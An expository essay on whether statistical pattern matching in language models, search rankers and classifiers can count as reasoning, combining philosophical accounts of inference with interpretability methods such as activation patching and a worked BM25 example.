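# Whether Statistical Pattern Matching Can Count as Machine Reasoning

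## What the question asks and which systems it is about

In statistical pattern matching, a program scores each new input with a function whose numerical weights come from many earlier examples. Most current artificial intelligence relies on it, and researchers disagree about whether a machine that works this way can reason.

The dispute involves three kinds of program. A search engine ranks documents for a query. A game-playing program chooses moves in games such as chess or Go, usually by examining possible continuations and estimating how good the resulting positions are. A diagnostic system takes a patient's symptoms, test results or scans and returns the diseases most likely to explain them. People now also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for all three jobs, and most of the argument is about them.

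Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey that argument. One camp takes the models' results in mathematics, programming and graduate-level science as a sign of human-like cognitive capacities. The other attributes them to memorisation and shallow pattern matching, and points to simple puzzles that the same models fail. Careful sceptics grant that the models produce text found nowhere in their training data. They claim that the models do well on cases close enough to the training examples (what statisticians call interpolation) and become unreliable further out. Part of the disagreement is over the word "reasoning". Some philosophers reserve it for a subject who appreciates why the premises support the conclusion, while others apply it to any computation of the right form.

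### Two senses of pattern matching

In exact pattern matching, a program compares an input with stored templates and responds when one fits. The classic case is ELIZA, a conversation program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gives the example of the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits it. The program cuts the sentence into four parts ("It seems that", "you", "hate", "me"), discards the opening words and inserts "hate" into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat a nonsense word in place of "hate" the same way. Without the final "me", the template doesn't fit, and the program tries the next one on its list. The last template on the list fits any input.

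Weizenbaum published these rules to lower his readers' opinion of the program. Once somebody explains a program's workings in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The phrase "only matching patterns" sounds dismissive largely because of cases like ELIZA, where pattern matching fully explains what the program does.

Statistical pattern matching scores each possible match, whereas ELIZA only determines whether a pattern matches. The idea of scoring is older than ELIZA. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky called templates "too limited in conception" for difficult problems and described a machine that tests a figure for a list of properties. For each class of figure, the machine multiplies together how common the class is, how often its members have each property that the figure has, and how often they lack each property that the figure lacks. It then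 chooses the class with the largest product.

Suppose a machine must tell the letter O from the letter L, and the two are equally common. A closed loop appears in 95% of printed O's (bad printing breaks the rest) and 5% of L's, while 10% of O's and 90% of L's consist of straight lines. If the machine is shown a square O, which has a closed loop and straight sides, the score for O is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.0475, and the score for L is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.0225. The machine answers O, by about two to one, although it has no stored picture of a square O. It can learn the percentages from examples. After each one, someone tells the machine the right letter and it adjusts a stored number for each property. On average, those numbers settle in proportion to the true frequencies. The method assumes that the properties are independent within each class, which Minsky called a very strong condition.

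Minsky treated pattern recognition as one of five problems, alongside search, learning, planning and induction. By search he meant going through candidate solutions, which is hopeless by itself, since he put the number of move choices in chess at about 10<sup>120</sup>. Pattern recognition reduces the work by identifying the kind of problem, so that the machine applies each method only where it suits. Learning uses earlier results to guide the search. Planning replaces the search with a smaller one, and induction builds the models of the environment that a machine needs for broad classes of problems. On this division, a program that contains a pattern recogniser can also do other jobs. However, Minsky expected separate mechanisms for these jobs, and a modern network has a single set of weights, so nobody can tell from its layout which of the five it does.

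### Neural networks and transformers

Taking logarithms turns the products in Minsky's scoring rule into sums. The machine then adds up weighted evidence, which is most of what one artificial neuron does. A neural network consists of layers of such units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them, passes the total through a fixed function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero) and sends the result to the next layer. Minsky warned that nets like his could only add up what the separate properties contributed, and would probably never recognise something like "a figure in two separate parts". Stacking layers removes that restriction, because a unit in a later layer can respond to a combination of properties even when each property is uninformative by itself.

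Training sets a network's weights, which at first do the task badly. A loss function measures how far the network's output on an example is from the desired output, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After millions or billions of examples, the network does the task well. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and the loss function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

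A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "To be or not to", a trained model assigns most of the probability to "be". It writes a passage by adding a likely token to the text and running again on the longer text. After this initial training, companies train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

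Nearly all language models are transformers, as are some document rankers and chess engines. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and revises that vector layer by layer in the light of the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" has to pick up something from "class". Attention heads do this moving of information. Each head computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The share of attention that position *t* gives to position *s* depends on how well the query *q* at *t* lines up with the key *k* at *s*:

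$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the denominator makes the shares add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the running vector at *t*. Each layer has many heads running in parallel, and training can make one track subjects and verbs while another links pronouns to nouns. Between the attention steps, ordinary layers of neurons transform each position separately. Barez and colleagues report that these layers often retrieve facts.

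A transformer's weights are fixed after training, but the model computes new attention shares for each input. The same weights can therefore route information differently in every sentence, and ELIZA has no comparable mechanism.

### Training, behaviour and mechanism

One can describe a trained network by the task it was trained on, by what it does in use, or by the steps that lead from its input to its output. Two networks can match on one of these descriptions and differ on another. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent language model should give "are" more probability than "is". The training task was next-token prediction, and the behaviour is the pair of probabilities. The mechanism might be a procedure that keeps track of the subject, "keys", or a cruder one that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Both procedures give the same answer on "The keys are", so a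 tester who used only such sentences could not tell them apart. Linguists therefore put a noun like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb, so that the two procedures give different answers. According to Millière and Buckner, modern models pass a wide range of such tests.

"It only matches patterns" can be a claim about training, about behaviour or about mechanism, and people who use the phrase seldom specify which.

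As a description of training, "statistical pattern matching" is nearly true by definition, since fitting weights to examples means extracting statistical regularities from them. Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, accepts the description on those terms but objects that it leaves out the algorithm. He compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is correct but does not explain the river's course. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a function from a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token. He concludes that its reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities in that function, with no explicit logical mechanism behind it. The function is a fair description of the model's inputs and outputs, but it would also fit a program that ran a theorem prover internally and reported the result as probabilities,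 so the conclusion about logic needs separate support. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training task that prediction is all a model does.

Other writers argue from behaviour. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gathers findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A", and that small formatting changes can change accuracy substantially even when the meaning stays the same. The paper takes these results to suggest that models use surface features to retrieve responses from training. This is a plausible hypothesis about mechanism, but other mechanisms could be just as sensitive to wording.

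*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a claim about the mechanism of reasoning in both people and machines. It argues that a neural network solves a problem by relating the input to patterns of knowledge at several levels of abstraction until the whole system settles on a response. The paper describes this process as neither shallow nor a fallback, and does not use "pattern matching" as an insult. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is also describing a mechanism when he says that models that write reasoning traces do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. He was speaking to Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), after an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Kambhampati did not dispute the result. Sébastien Bubeck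 of OpenAI told the magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied, in effect, that people also want the model to be right for the right reason so that they can trust its next answer.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A claim about mechanism needs evidence from inside the network. One source is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some feature from the network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard case, a classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a language model's vectors. For the sentence about the keys, the probe would predict whether the subject is singular or plural. If it succeeds on sentences outside its training data, the information is present in the vectors it reads.

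A probe can recover information that the network does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which the probed property was random noise with respect to the network's task. Probes still recovered the property at well above chance. Networks evidently encode a good deal of information they do not use, so a successful probe is a reason to check whether the network uses what the probe found.

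In ablation, researchers switch off part of the network by replacing its activity with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and see what goes wrong. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, and its verbs then agreed less well with their subjects. This is good evidence that the model was using the information. But ablation is imprecise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activity reflects that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a part can spoil the answer by damaging the information about any of these.

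Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen part with the saved version. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. What the experiment tests depends on how the two prompts differ. If an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence replaced the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would locate the parts of the model that handle language.

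Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain and replaced the activity in one early part with activity saved from a vacuum cleaner recording. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's answer changed. The same swap at either of the next two layers also changed the answer.

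Each of those parts was enough to change the answer, but the network may not need any particular one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two toy circuits. In the first, either of two parts can do the job alone, so ablating one changes nothing, and a careless experimenter will wrongly conclude that it does no work. Some language models behave like this. When researchers disable an attention head, a previously idle backup head takes over much of its role, about 70% of it in one study. In the second circuit, the job takes both parts together, so patching the right activity into just one has no effect, and this time patching is the test that misses a working part. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere, which is safe only when a single part carries the information by itself. *A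 Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically that, in an idealised model with enough redundancy, patching any one part flips the decision but ablating any one part does not.

Researchers usually patch one part at a time and then combine the results into an account of the whole circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, question that step. If patching a head raises the score of the right answer by 0.5, patching single parts generally cannot show whether it would still do so after a change in an earlier head. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they looked for between two parts was more than ten times as visible, by a mean-square measure, when they patched both parts at once. They also directly tested the assumption that a head's effect stays the same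 when an earlier head changes, using a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The assumption held up there, since changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its usual size. They call this result exploratory, and it concerns one connection in one small model. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, so a circuit found on sentences about landmarks may have little to do with how the same model handles a syllogism.

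## What a process must do to count as reasoning

Patching experiments can show which parts of a network an answer depends on. Those parts may count as reasoning under one account of reasoning and not under another. Philosophers mostly discuss reasoning as inference, the step from premises to a conclusion. Some of their accounts limit inference to reflective people, while others would extend it to a bird guarding its nest.

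Three cases illustrate the differences. The first is an inference by modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Someone remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The second is an image classifier, a neural network that labels a photograph of a dog "dog". The third is a physician who sees a band of blisters on one side of a patient's chest and thinks "shingles" before consciously considering anything else.

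### The taking condition

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian placed the rain inference between them, at "System 1.5", because it is quick and takes little attention but is also conscious and voluntary. He limited his account of inference to thinking at that level or above. Under his taking condition, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

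Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends the condition by asking what role inference must play in a theory of knowledge. When a person infers, the premises become her reason for believing the conclusion, that reason can be good or bad, and she is answerable for how well she reasoned. The argument depends mainly on the last requirement. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody blames a person for hers, because it isn't something she does. Inferring must therefore be an action she takes to find out what else there is reason to believe, with some view of how the premises help her do so.

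His example of what goes wrong without these is a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the man isn't inferring the second from the first. A process that only produces one belief after another could be like this at every step, even if the sequence looked sensible from outside.

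The everyday rain inference seems to lack the required state, since few people who make it think "these premises support this conclusion." Boghossian replies that they tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion. A new phone owner follows the unlocking steps deliberately. A month later she follows them without thinking about them, but they still guide her, and she can recall them when something goes wrong. Similarly, it is always appropriate to put "so" before a conclusion, even one reached quickly. On this account, the physician would meet the condition if she tacitly took the blisters to be a reason for the diagnosis and this guided her to it.

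On Boghossian's account, the dog classifier fails because nobody holds machines responsible for their reasoning, only (at best) the people who design, build or use them. This has nothing to do with pattern matching, since a program that proved theorems by strict logic would fail in the same way. He also presents his notion of reasoning as the one that matters to the theory of knowledge, and grants that a thinner notion, of transitions sensitive to content, may fit what people call inference in machines. So his account does not address most of the dispute about mechanism.

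### Carroll's regress

The standard objection to the condition comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has an argument with two premises, A and B, and a conclusion, Z. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and asks Achilles to write down a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, and asks for D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The requests continue in the same way, and some months later the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

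A rule of inference can't be just another premise, because the thinker would need a further rule to use it. The same difficulty seems to arise if taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief. Boghossian finds a regress both in how the thinker reaches this state and in how she applies it. She apparently reaches it by inferring that arguments of this kind are good, and applying it to the case in hand looks like another inference.

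Boghossian answers the worry about getting into the taking state by saying that the thinker simply sees, by intuition, that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be too. He answers the worry about getting out of it with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls his strokes without any inference in mid-rally. The example is good, but it also helps the critics. If a general intention can control a stroke directly, perhaps a rule of logic can control a thought directly, with no taking in between. Boghossian resists this because of the case of the depressive. He thinks that without the taking state, nothing separates inference from association.

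Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, argues for dropping the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, allows that the condition is coherent but argues that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily credit to inference. *Inference and the taking condition* keeps the condition but treats taking as an aspect of believing, so there is no separate belief to start the regress. Nicholas Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, replaces the belief with a feeling that the conclusion follows.

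*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) starts from a different piece of evidence. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". It is similarly odd to say "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so", and according to the paper, any account of inference should explain why. Boghossian thinks the taking condition explains it. Whether or not he is right, the oddity can be used to test accounts of inference without assuming that condition from the start.

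### Animals and unconscious thought

Critics also complain that the condition over-intellectualises inference, excluding animals and most human thinking. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith contrasts a frog with a piping plover. The frog will snap up every lead pellet rolled past it as if it were a fly. The plover lures predators from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's behaviour as reasoning because what the bird now sees interacts with information it has stored, and the interaction depends on the content of both.

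Boghossian accepts that his account excludes the plover, since he doubts that the bird could have done otherwise. He includes young children because he conjectures that they grasp the idea of one thing following from another at around three or four. Excluding unconscious inference in adults is harder to justify, because experiments provide evidence that it occurs.

*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2018) surveys some of that evidence. In one experiment, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed *p* for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for people to notice it, yet people processed *q* more readily afterwards. When the experimenters flashed *q* instead, people did not process *p* more readily, although the opening sentence had mentioned both. An association between *p* and *q* ought to work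 in both directions, at least roughly, whereas modus ponens works only from *p* to *q*. The experiment therefore shows a step that follows the direction of the rule in people who were unaware of one of the premises. It doesn't show a complete inference, because processing *q* more readily is less than forming a new belief.

### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this kind of step as the core of inference and call it a bare inferential transition. A transition from state A to state B counts if it meets three conditions:

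1. Both states are "discursive", which means that they have parts arranged as words are in a sentence. A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere and each piece still shows some of the scene. The sentence "bananas are often yellow" has right and wrong places to cut.
2. The system has a rule built into its architecture, and A fits the "if" side of the rule, and B the "then" side, because of how their parts are arranged.
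3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

On this account, a system has a rule built in if, other things being equal, it produces the matching output whenever it receives an input with the right structure. It doesn't have to represent the rule anywhere. This avoids Carroll's regress, because a mind built this way goes directly from A and B to Z, so Achilles doesn't need premise C. The rule must also be a logical one. A fixed routine that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" doesn't qualify, because its rule is specific to rain.

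Evidence affects inferences and associations differently. Someone who infers that a thing is yellow because it is a banana will stop if she learns that bananas are really red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. If she merely associates the thought of bananas with the thought of yellow, the link will survive this evidence and break only if she experiences one without the other.

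On this view, the built-in rule already provides most of what Boghossian wants from taking, because it guides the thinker to the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a "rich" version of the transition for thinkers who are also disposed to think "P, therefore Q". They imagine a logician who has come to reject modus ponens. Her mind still makes the transition, but she wouldn't endorse it, so she has only the bare version.

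The rain inference easily meets both conditions, whether or not it is conscious. The dog classifier meets neither, because a grid of pixels has no sentence-like parts and no rule of logic leads from fur and ears to "dog". The physician's diagnosis could be an inference or an association. She may unconsciously combine "a band of blisters on one side usually means shingles" with what she sees. Or years of practice may have tied the sight to the word, so that what began as an inference has become an association that still feels like one. Telling her that the clinic's patients today are actors in make-up would be a better test than speed. If she is making an inference, she should stop concluding that they have shingles, while an association would keep bringing shingles to mind.

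The account has trouble with steps that depend on meaning. "Apples are red" supports "apples are coloured", but the two sentences have the same structure, so a rule based on structure alone would also allow the step to "apples are square". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the thinker either uses the extra premise "if something is red, it is coloured", which makes the step a modus ponens, or is only associating. They treat this as a prediction, since an association should fade with the right retraining. Their treatment of reasoning from evidence to a probable conclusion is less settled. It relies on models that attach probabilities to sentence-like thoughts, and if human brains do this kind of reasoning some other way, much medical reasoning falls outside the account. The demand for sentence-like parts is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it is unclear what would count as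 a part of a vector.

### Content-specific and content-independent computation

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from content-independent computational steps (he calls the latter "non-content-specific"), and the distinction doesn't depend on sentence-like format. A good computational step leads from true inputs to outputs that are true or likely to be true. The step is content-specific if it does so only because of the particular things its input and output are about, and content-independent if it would work as well for other contents.

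One test for the difference is whether the right treatment of one input tells you how to treat another. A system that goes from "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" should also go from "all meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish". But a learned step from "dog" to "barks" doesn't tell you what to infer about parrots. Shea places ordinary image classifiers on the content-specific side, because knowing which pictures should get the label "train" doesn't tell you which should get "cherry". The dog classifier and, most likely, the physician's snap judgement belong there too.

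Whether a process is content-independent depends on the level of description. Every network multiplies and adds in the same way for every input, so its arithmetic is content-independent whatever the network does. Shea's distinction applies instead to the patterns of activity that stand for things, such as edges, shapes or words. To apply it to a given network, we must first find out what the network's internal states stand for.

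The training method also doesn't show whether a process counts as reasoning. Shea reports that a network with a separate memory store learned to tell which item played a given role in a story, even when the answer went against the correlations in its training data. He also notes that some parts of transformers seem to pick out the object of a sentence more or less regardless of which word it is. Learning from examples can therefore produce a procedure that no longer depends on those particular examples.

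Content-specific steps are quick to run, but they take a lot of training and are unreliable outside the range they were trained on. A content-independent procedure works on new material, but it has to be given the right material, and there are soon too many combinations of stored facts to try. Shea thinks human concepts are valuable because they can be used in both styles. For example, an animal's appearance can activate the concept CAT, which can then be used in a syllogism. People also take direct steps between concepts, such as from "whale" to "mammal", without using any general rule.

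"Content-independent" describes how general a step is, and Shea doesn't use it to define reasoning. One of his own examples of a content-independent procedure is measuring how similar a new situation is to each remembered one, which closely fits the popular picture of pattern matching. Minsky's letter recogniser mixes content-independent and content-specific elements in a single calculation, since it does the same multiplication for every letter but uses percentages specific to O or to L. A physician who worked out the odds of shingles by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would be doing much the same. Whether general steps make up reasoning depends on which steps they are and what the system does with them.

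### Judging by similarity

Cameron Buckner's 2019 account is the least demanding one that still tries to separate inference from mere association. Buckner looked for the minimum that a creature without language must do to count as making a rational inference. He argues that practical inferences, the ones that lead to action, are judgements about what kind of situation this is, and that a creature can make them based on similarity. For example, a plover stays put because an approaching animal resembles one that walked past yesterday and did no harm.

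To be rational in this sense, a similarity judgement must respond to how the features of the situation fit together, and the features it compares must actually correlate with the outcome in the creature's environment. As Millière and Buckner describe the view, the representations can be maps or models instead of sentences, and the procedures can be heuristics suited to the environment instead of rules of logic. The view excludes a system that only triggers memorised input-output pairs.

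The physician easily qualifies if she has learned to see the features that matter, and expert diagnosis is close to the central case the account is meant to cover. The rain inference also qualifies, because the account sets a lower bound that more sophisticated reasoning can exceed. Whether the dog classifier qualifies depends partly on its internal workings. A network that compares the arrangement of muzzle, ears and legs has a fair claim to meet the representational requirement. A network that relies on the grass that dogs tend to stand on in its training photographs is using a shortcut, and its success depends on how people take pictures. Even the better network only attaches a label, though, whereas Buckner's animals use their judgements to decide what to do.

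An account this broad may count too many processes as reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make that complaint about Kornblith's account, in which states interact through their content, because it would cover early vision and much else that they don't regard as inference. Buckner's requirements partly answer the complaint. The depressive's habit, for example, would presumably not meet them, because having fun is no sign of suffering. But similarity and fit both come in degrees, and it is hard to say where a well-adapted association stops and a minimal inference starts. If Buckner is right, saying that a machine only matches patterns is not an objection to its reasoning unless the critic also says which patterns it matches and how.

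### Inference in vision and in statistics

Scientists used "inference" more loosely long before neural networks existed. In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz wrote of unconscious inferences in vision. The image on the retina is flat and fits many possible scenes, but the visual system somehow arrives at one three-dimensional scene, usually the right one. Boghossian sets these processes aside because a person has no rational control over them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also exclude early vision, but only because its rules aren't rules of logic. On Helmholtz's usage, the dog classifier is a fairly clear case of inference, since it too gets from an ambiguous array of light to a conclusion about an object.

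Statisticians require even less of an inference. As Højer explains, they use the word for generalising from sample data, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. Every run of the dog classifier is an inference in this sense, and so is reading a value off a line drawn through some points. Højer would like researchers to say "inference" where they now say that language models reason, because "inference" does not suggest thinking.

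He also proposes a way to measure how closely a model keeps to a rule of logic. Take all the pairs in which text *y* follows from text *x* by the rule, modus ponens for instance. The model respects the rule to within a margin δ if, for every such pair,

$$p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

and if this still holds when someone rewords *x* without changing its logic. The measure has a snag. From "it rained", "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "if it rained, the match is off", two different conclusions follow, and a model can't give both of them a probability near one. The formula therefore works only where the problem calls for a single answer. It also measures behaviour alone, so an enormous table of stored answers would get full marks.

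### Four questions to ask of a machine

These accounts disagree less about the facts than about which facts matter. Most of what divides them comes down to four questions.

For Kornblith, the decisive question is whether the output depends on intermediate states that represent something, since he requires little more than representations that interact through their content. Buckner and the defenders of bare inferential transitions also require this dependence, but they add further conditions. Probes can suggest whether a network has such states, but patching or ablation is needed to show that the network uses them.

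Shea distinguishes processes by whether they follow the same procedure whatever the content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require such a procedure for a bare inferential transition, along with sentence-like states and a rule of logic. A process whose procedure varies with content could still count as inference by Buckner's standard.

One test is whether the process still works on inputs unlike its training data. This matters most on Buckner's account, which contrasts reasoning with memorised pairs. At a workshop that Kasprowicz describes in *Who Is About to Reason in Science?*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar proposed robustness, meaning consistently high performance in varied circumstances, as a criterion of reasoning for both humans and machines. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would treat failure on this test as evidence against reasoning but not proof, because a mind can have a rule built in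 and still break it often when another process interferes. That allowance is fair to people, who are easily swayed by what an argument is about, but anyone who relies on it has to identify the interfering process.

Only Boghossian's account says that a system must treat its premises as support for its conclusion for anything it does to count as inference. By that standard, a language model without beliefs can't reason, however good its answers are. This is also the hardest of the four criteria to test. A program can print "therefore" between two sentences because the word often appears there, so the word alone doesn't show whether the program drew its conclusion because it took the premises to support it.

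## How search engines match a query to documents

Search engines ranked documents by counting words long before they used neural networks. This method needs no information about what the words mean, and many search engines still use it to make their first selection of documents.

### Counting words

Term frequency is the number of times a query word occurs in a document. Inverse document frequency, or IDF, measures how rare the word is in the whole collection. Rare words matter more because they narrow the search to fewer documents. Long documents tend to contain more occurrences of any word, so a length correction gives each occurrence less weight in a long document.

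BM25, a formula from the 1990s, combines the three. The score of document *d* for query *q* is a sum over the query words *t*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{t,d}+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f_{t,d}$ is the term frequency, $|d|$ is the document's length in words, and $L$ is the average length. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The setting *b* controls how much length matters, and *k* controls how quickly repeated mentions stop adding to the score. The fraction never exceeds *k* + 1, however often a word occurs.

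Suppose that a collection has 1,000 documents with an average length of ten words, and somebody types "cactus water". "Cactus" occurs in 9 of the documents and "water" in 200, so their IDFs are 4.657 and 1.608. Two of the documents are:

- A: "Give a cactus water once every two weeks." (8 words)
- B: "Water ferns daily, water roses weekly and water lawns with rain water." (12 words)

With the common settings *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, the fraction for each query word in A is 2.2 / (1 + 1.02), or 1.089. "Water" occurs four times in B, which is longer, so its fraction there is 8.8 / (4 + 1.38), or 1.636.

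| Document | Points for "cactus" | Points for "water" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.07 | 1.75 | 6.82 |
| B | 0 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

A plain count of query words would rank B first, with four matches to A's two. BM25 ranks A first because "cactus" is rare and because four mentions of "water" add less than twice as much to the score as one mention. A third document, "Succulents store moisture, so let their soil dry out first", would score zero because it contains none of the query words, although a cactus owner might find it the most useful of the three.

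BM25 matches each word exactly and then adds up weighted evidence, much as Minsky's letter recogniser does. The weights come from counting documents, so the program doesn't need examples of good and bad answers, except perhaps to tune *k* and *b*.

### Transformers that read the query and document together

A cross-encoder is a transformer that takes the query and one document as a single text and scores the document's relevance. Attention heads move information between the words of the query and the document, and eventually into a special summary token at the start of the text. A small classifier turns that token's final vector into the score. Engineers train the network on queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, often from a large collection called MS MARCO. This is statistical pattern matching in the full sense, with tens or hundreds of millions of fitted weights.

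A cross-encoder has to run once for every pair of query and document, which is too slow for a whole collection. Usually BM25 or another fast method selects candidates first, and the cross-encoder then reorders them.

Researchers commonly grade rankings by a measure called nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. *DecisionRank* (2026) states it as

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\text{IDCG@10}}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

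where $g_r$ is the relevance of the document at rank *r*, and IDCG@10 is the value that the sum would have for the best possible ranking. Most researchers multiply the result by 100. If a query has a single relevant document, a system gets 100 for putting it first, 50 for putting it third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten.

In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) had a cross-encoder re-rank the first 1,000 documents that BM25 returned for each query. Re-ranking raised the score from 49.6 to 69.3. They then hid the query's words wherever they occurred in the documents, which would have left BM25 with no words to match, but the cross-encoder still scored 49.9. It must therefore use more than shared words, although it may have guessed some of the hidden ones from their context, since its early training consisted largely of filling in missing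 words.

When Rau and Kamps hid everything in the documents except the query's words, the cross-encoder's score fell to 31.7, far below BM25's score on the same words. They conclude that the cross-encoder makes poor use of exact matches. The score may instead have fallen because the network had never been trained on documents made up mostly of blanks. Experiments that change only the input can't settle which explanation is right, because they don't show which steps the network takes.

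### Matching heads and word rarity in MiniLM

In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) looked for those steps in MiniLM, a small 12-layer cross-encoder. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one part of the network sends directly to another and holds the rest fixed. They used pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For a query about Quebec, the first document might be "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and the second would add either the word "Quebec" again or a related word, "Toronto". They could then trace the effect of the extra word backwards from the score to find the attention heads that carried it.

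Thirteen attention heads in the first nine layers do the matching. In these heads, each word attends mostly to copies of itself and a little to words with similar meanings. The total attention that a query word gives to the document's words works as a "soft" term frequency, in which "Toronto" counts as a fraction of a match for the query word "Quebec". To test this, Lu and colleagues replaced the output of all thirteen heads with its average, and the mean score of documents with a repeated query word dropped from 5.1 to −4.4.

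The same heads also reproduce BM25's other adjustments, at least roughly. In most of them, the first mention of a query word raises attention sharply and later mentions add little. The effect of document length is less clear. When Lu and colleagues appended irrelevant sentences, the attention values rose while the document's score fell, so later parts of the network must somehow separate length from matching.

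MiniLM stores word rarity in its embedding matrix, the table that holds a starting vector for every token in its vocabulary. Lu and colleagues split the table into independent directions and found that tokens' values along the strongest one had a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard measure of rarity. They then edited single values. For the query "computer science department number", making "computer" look rarer raised the score of a document containing only the word "computer" repeated, and making it look more common lowered the score. The effect partly reversed for some sizes of edit. This is causal evidence that the network uses the stored rarity. However, the experiment only measured the scores of artificial documents, so it doesn't show how much such edits would reorder real search results.

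Four heads near the end combine the two kinds of information. One passes on mainly the matches for the rarest query words, another mainly those for common words, and the other two cover the range between. Lu and colleagues suspected that the four heads were adding up soft term frequencies weighted by rarity, as BM25 does with exact term frequencies.

To test this, they tried to predict MiniLM's scores with a linear formula. For each query word, the formula used the stored rarity, the soft term frequency from the thirteen heads, and the product of the two. They fitted a separate version for each query length, using 12 datasets. The formula's predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with MiniLM's actual scores, compared with 0.46 for plain BM25. Some of that lead is unsurprising because the formula, unlike BM25, uses numbers taken from inside the network.

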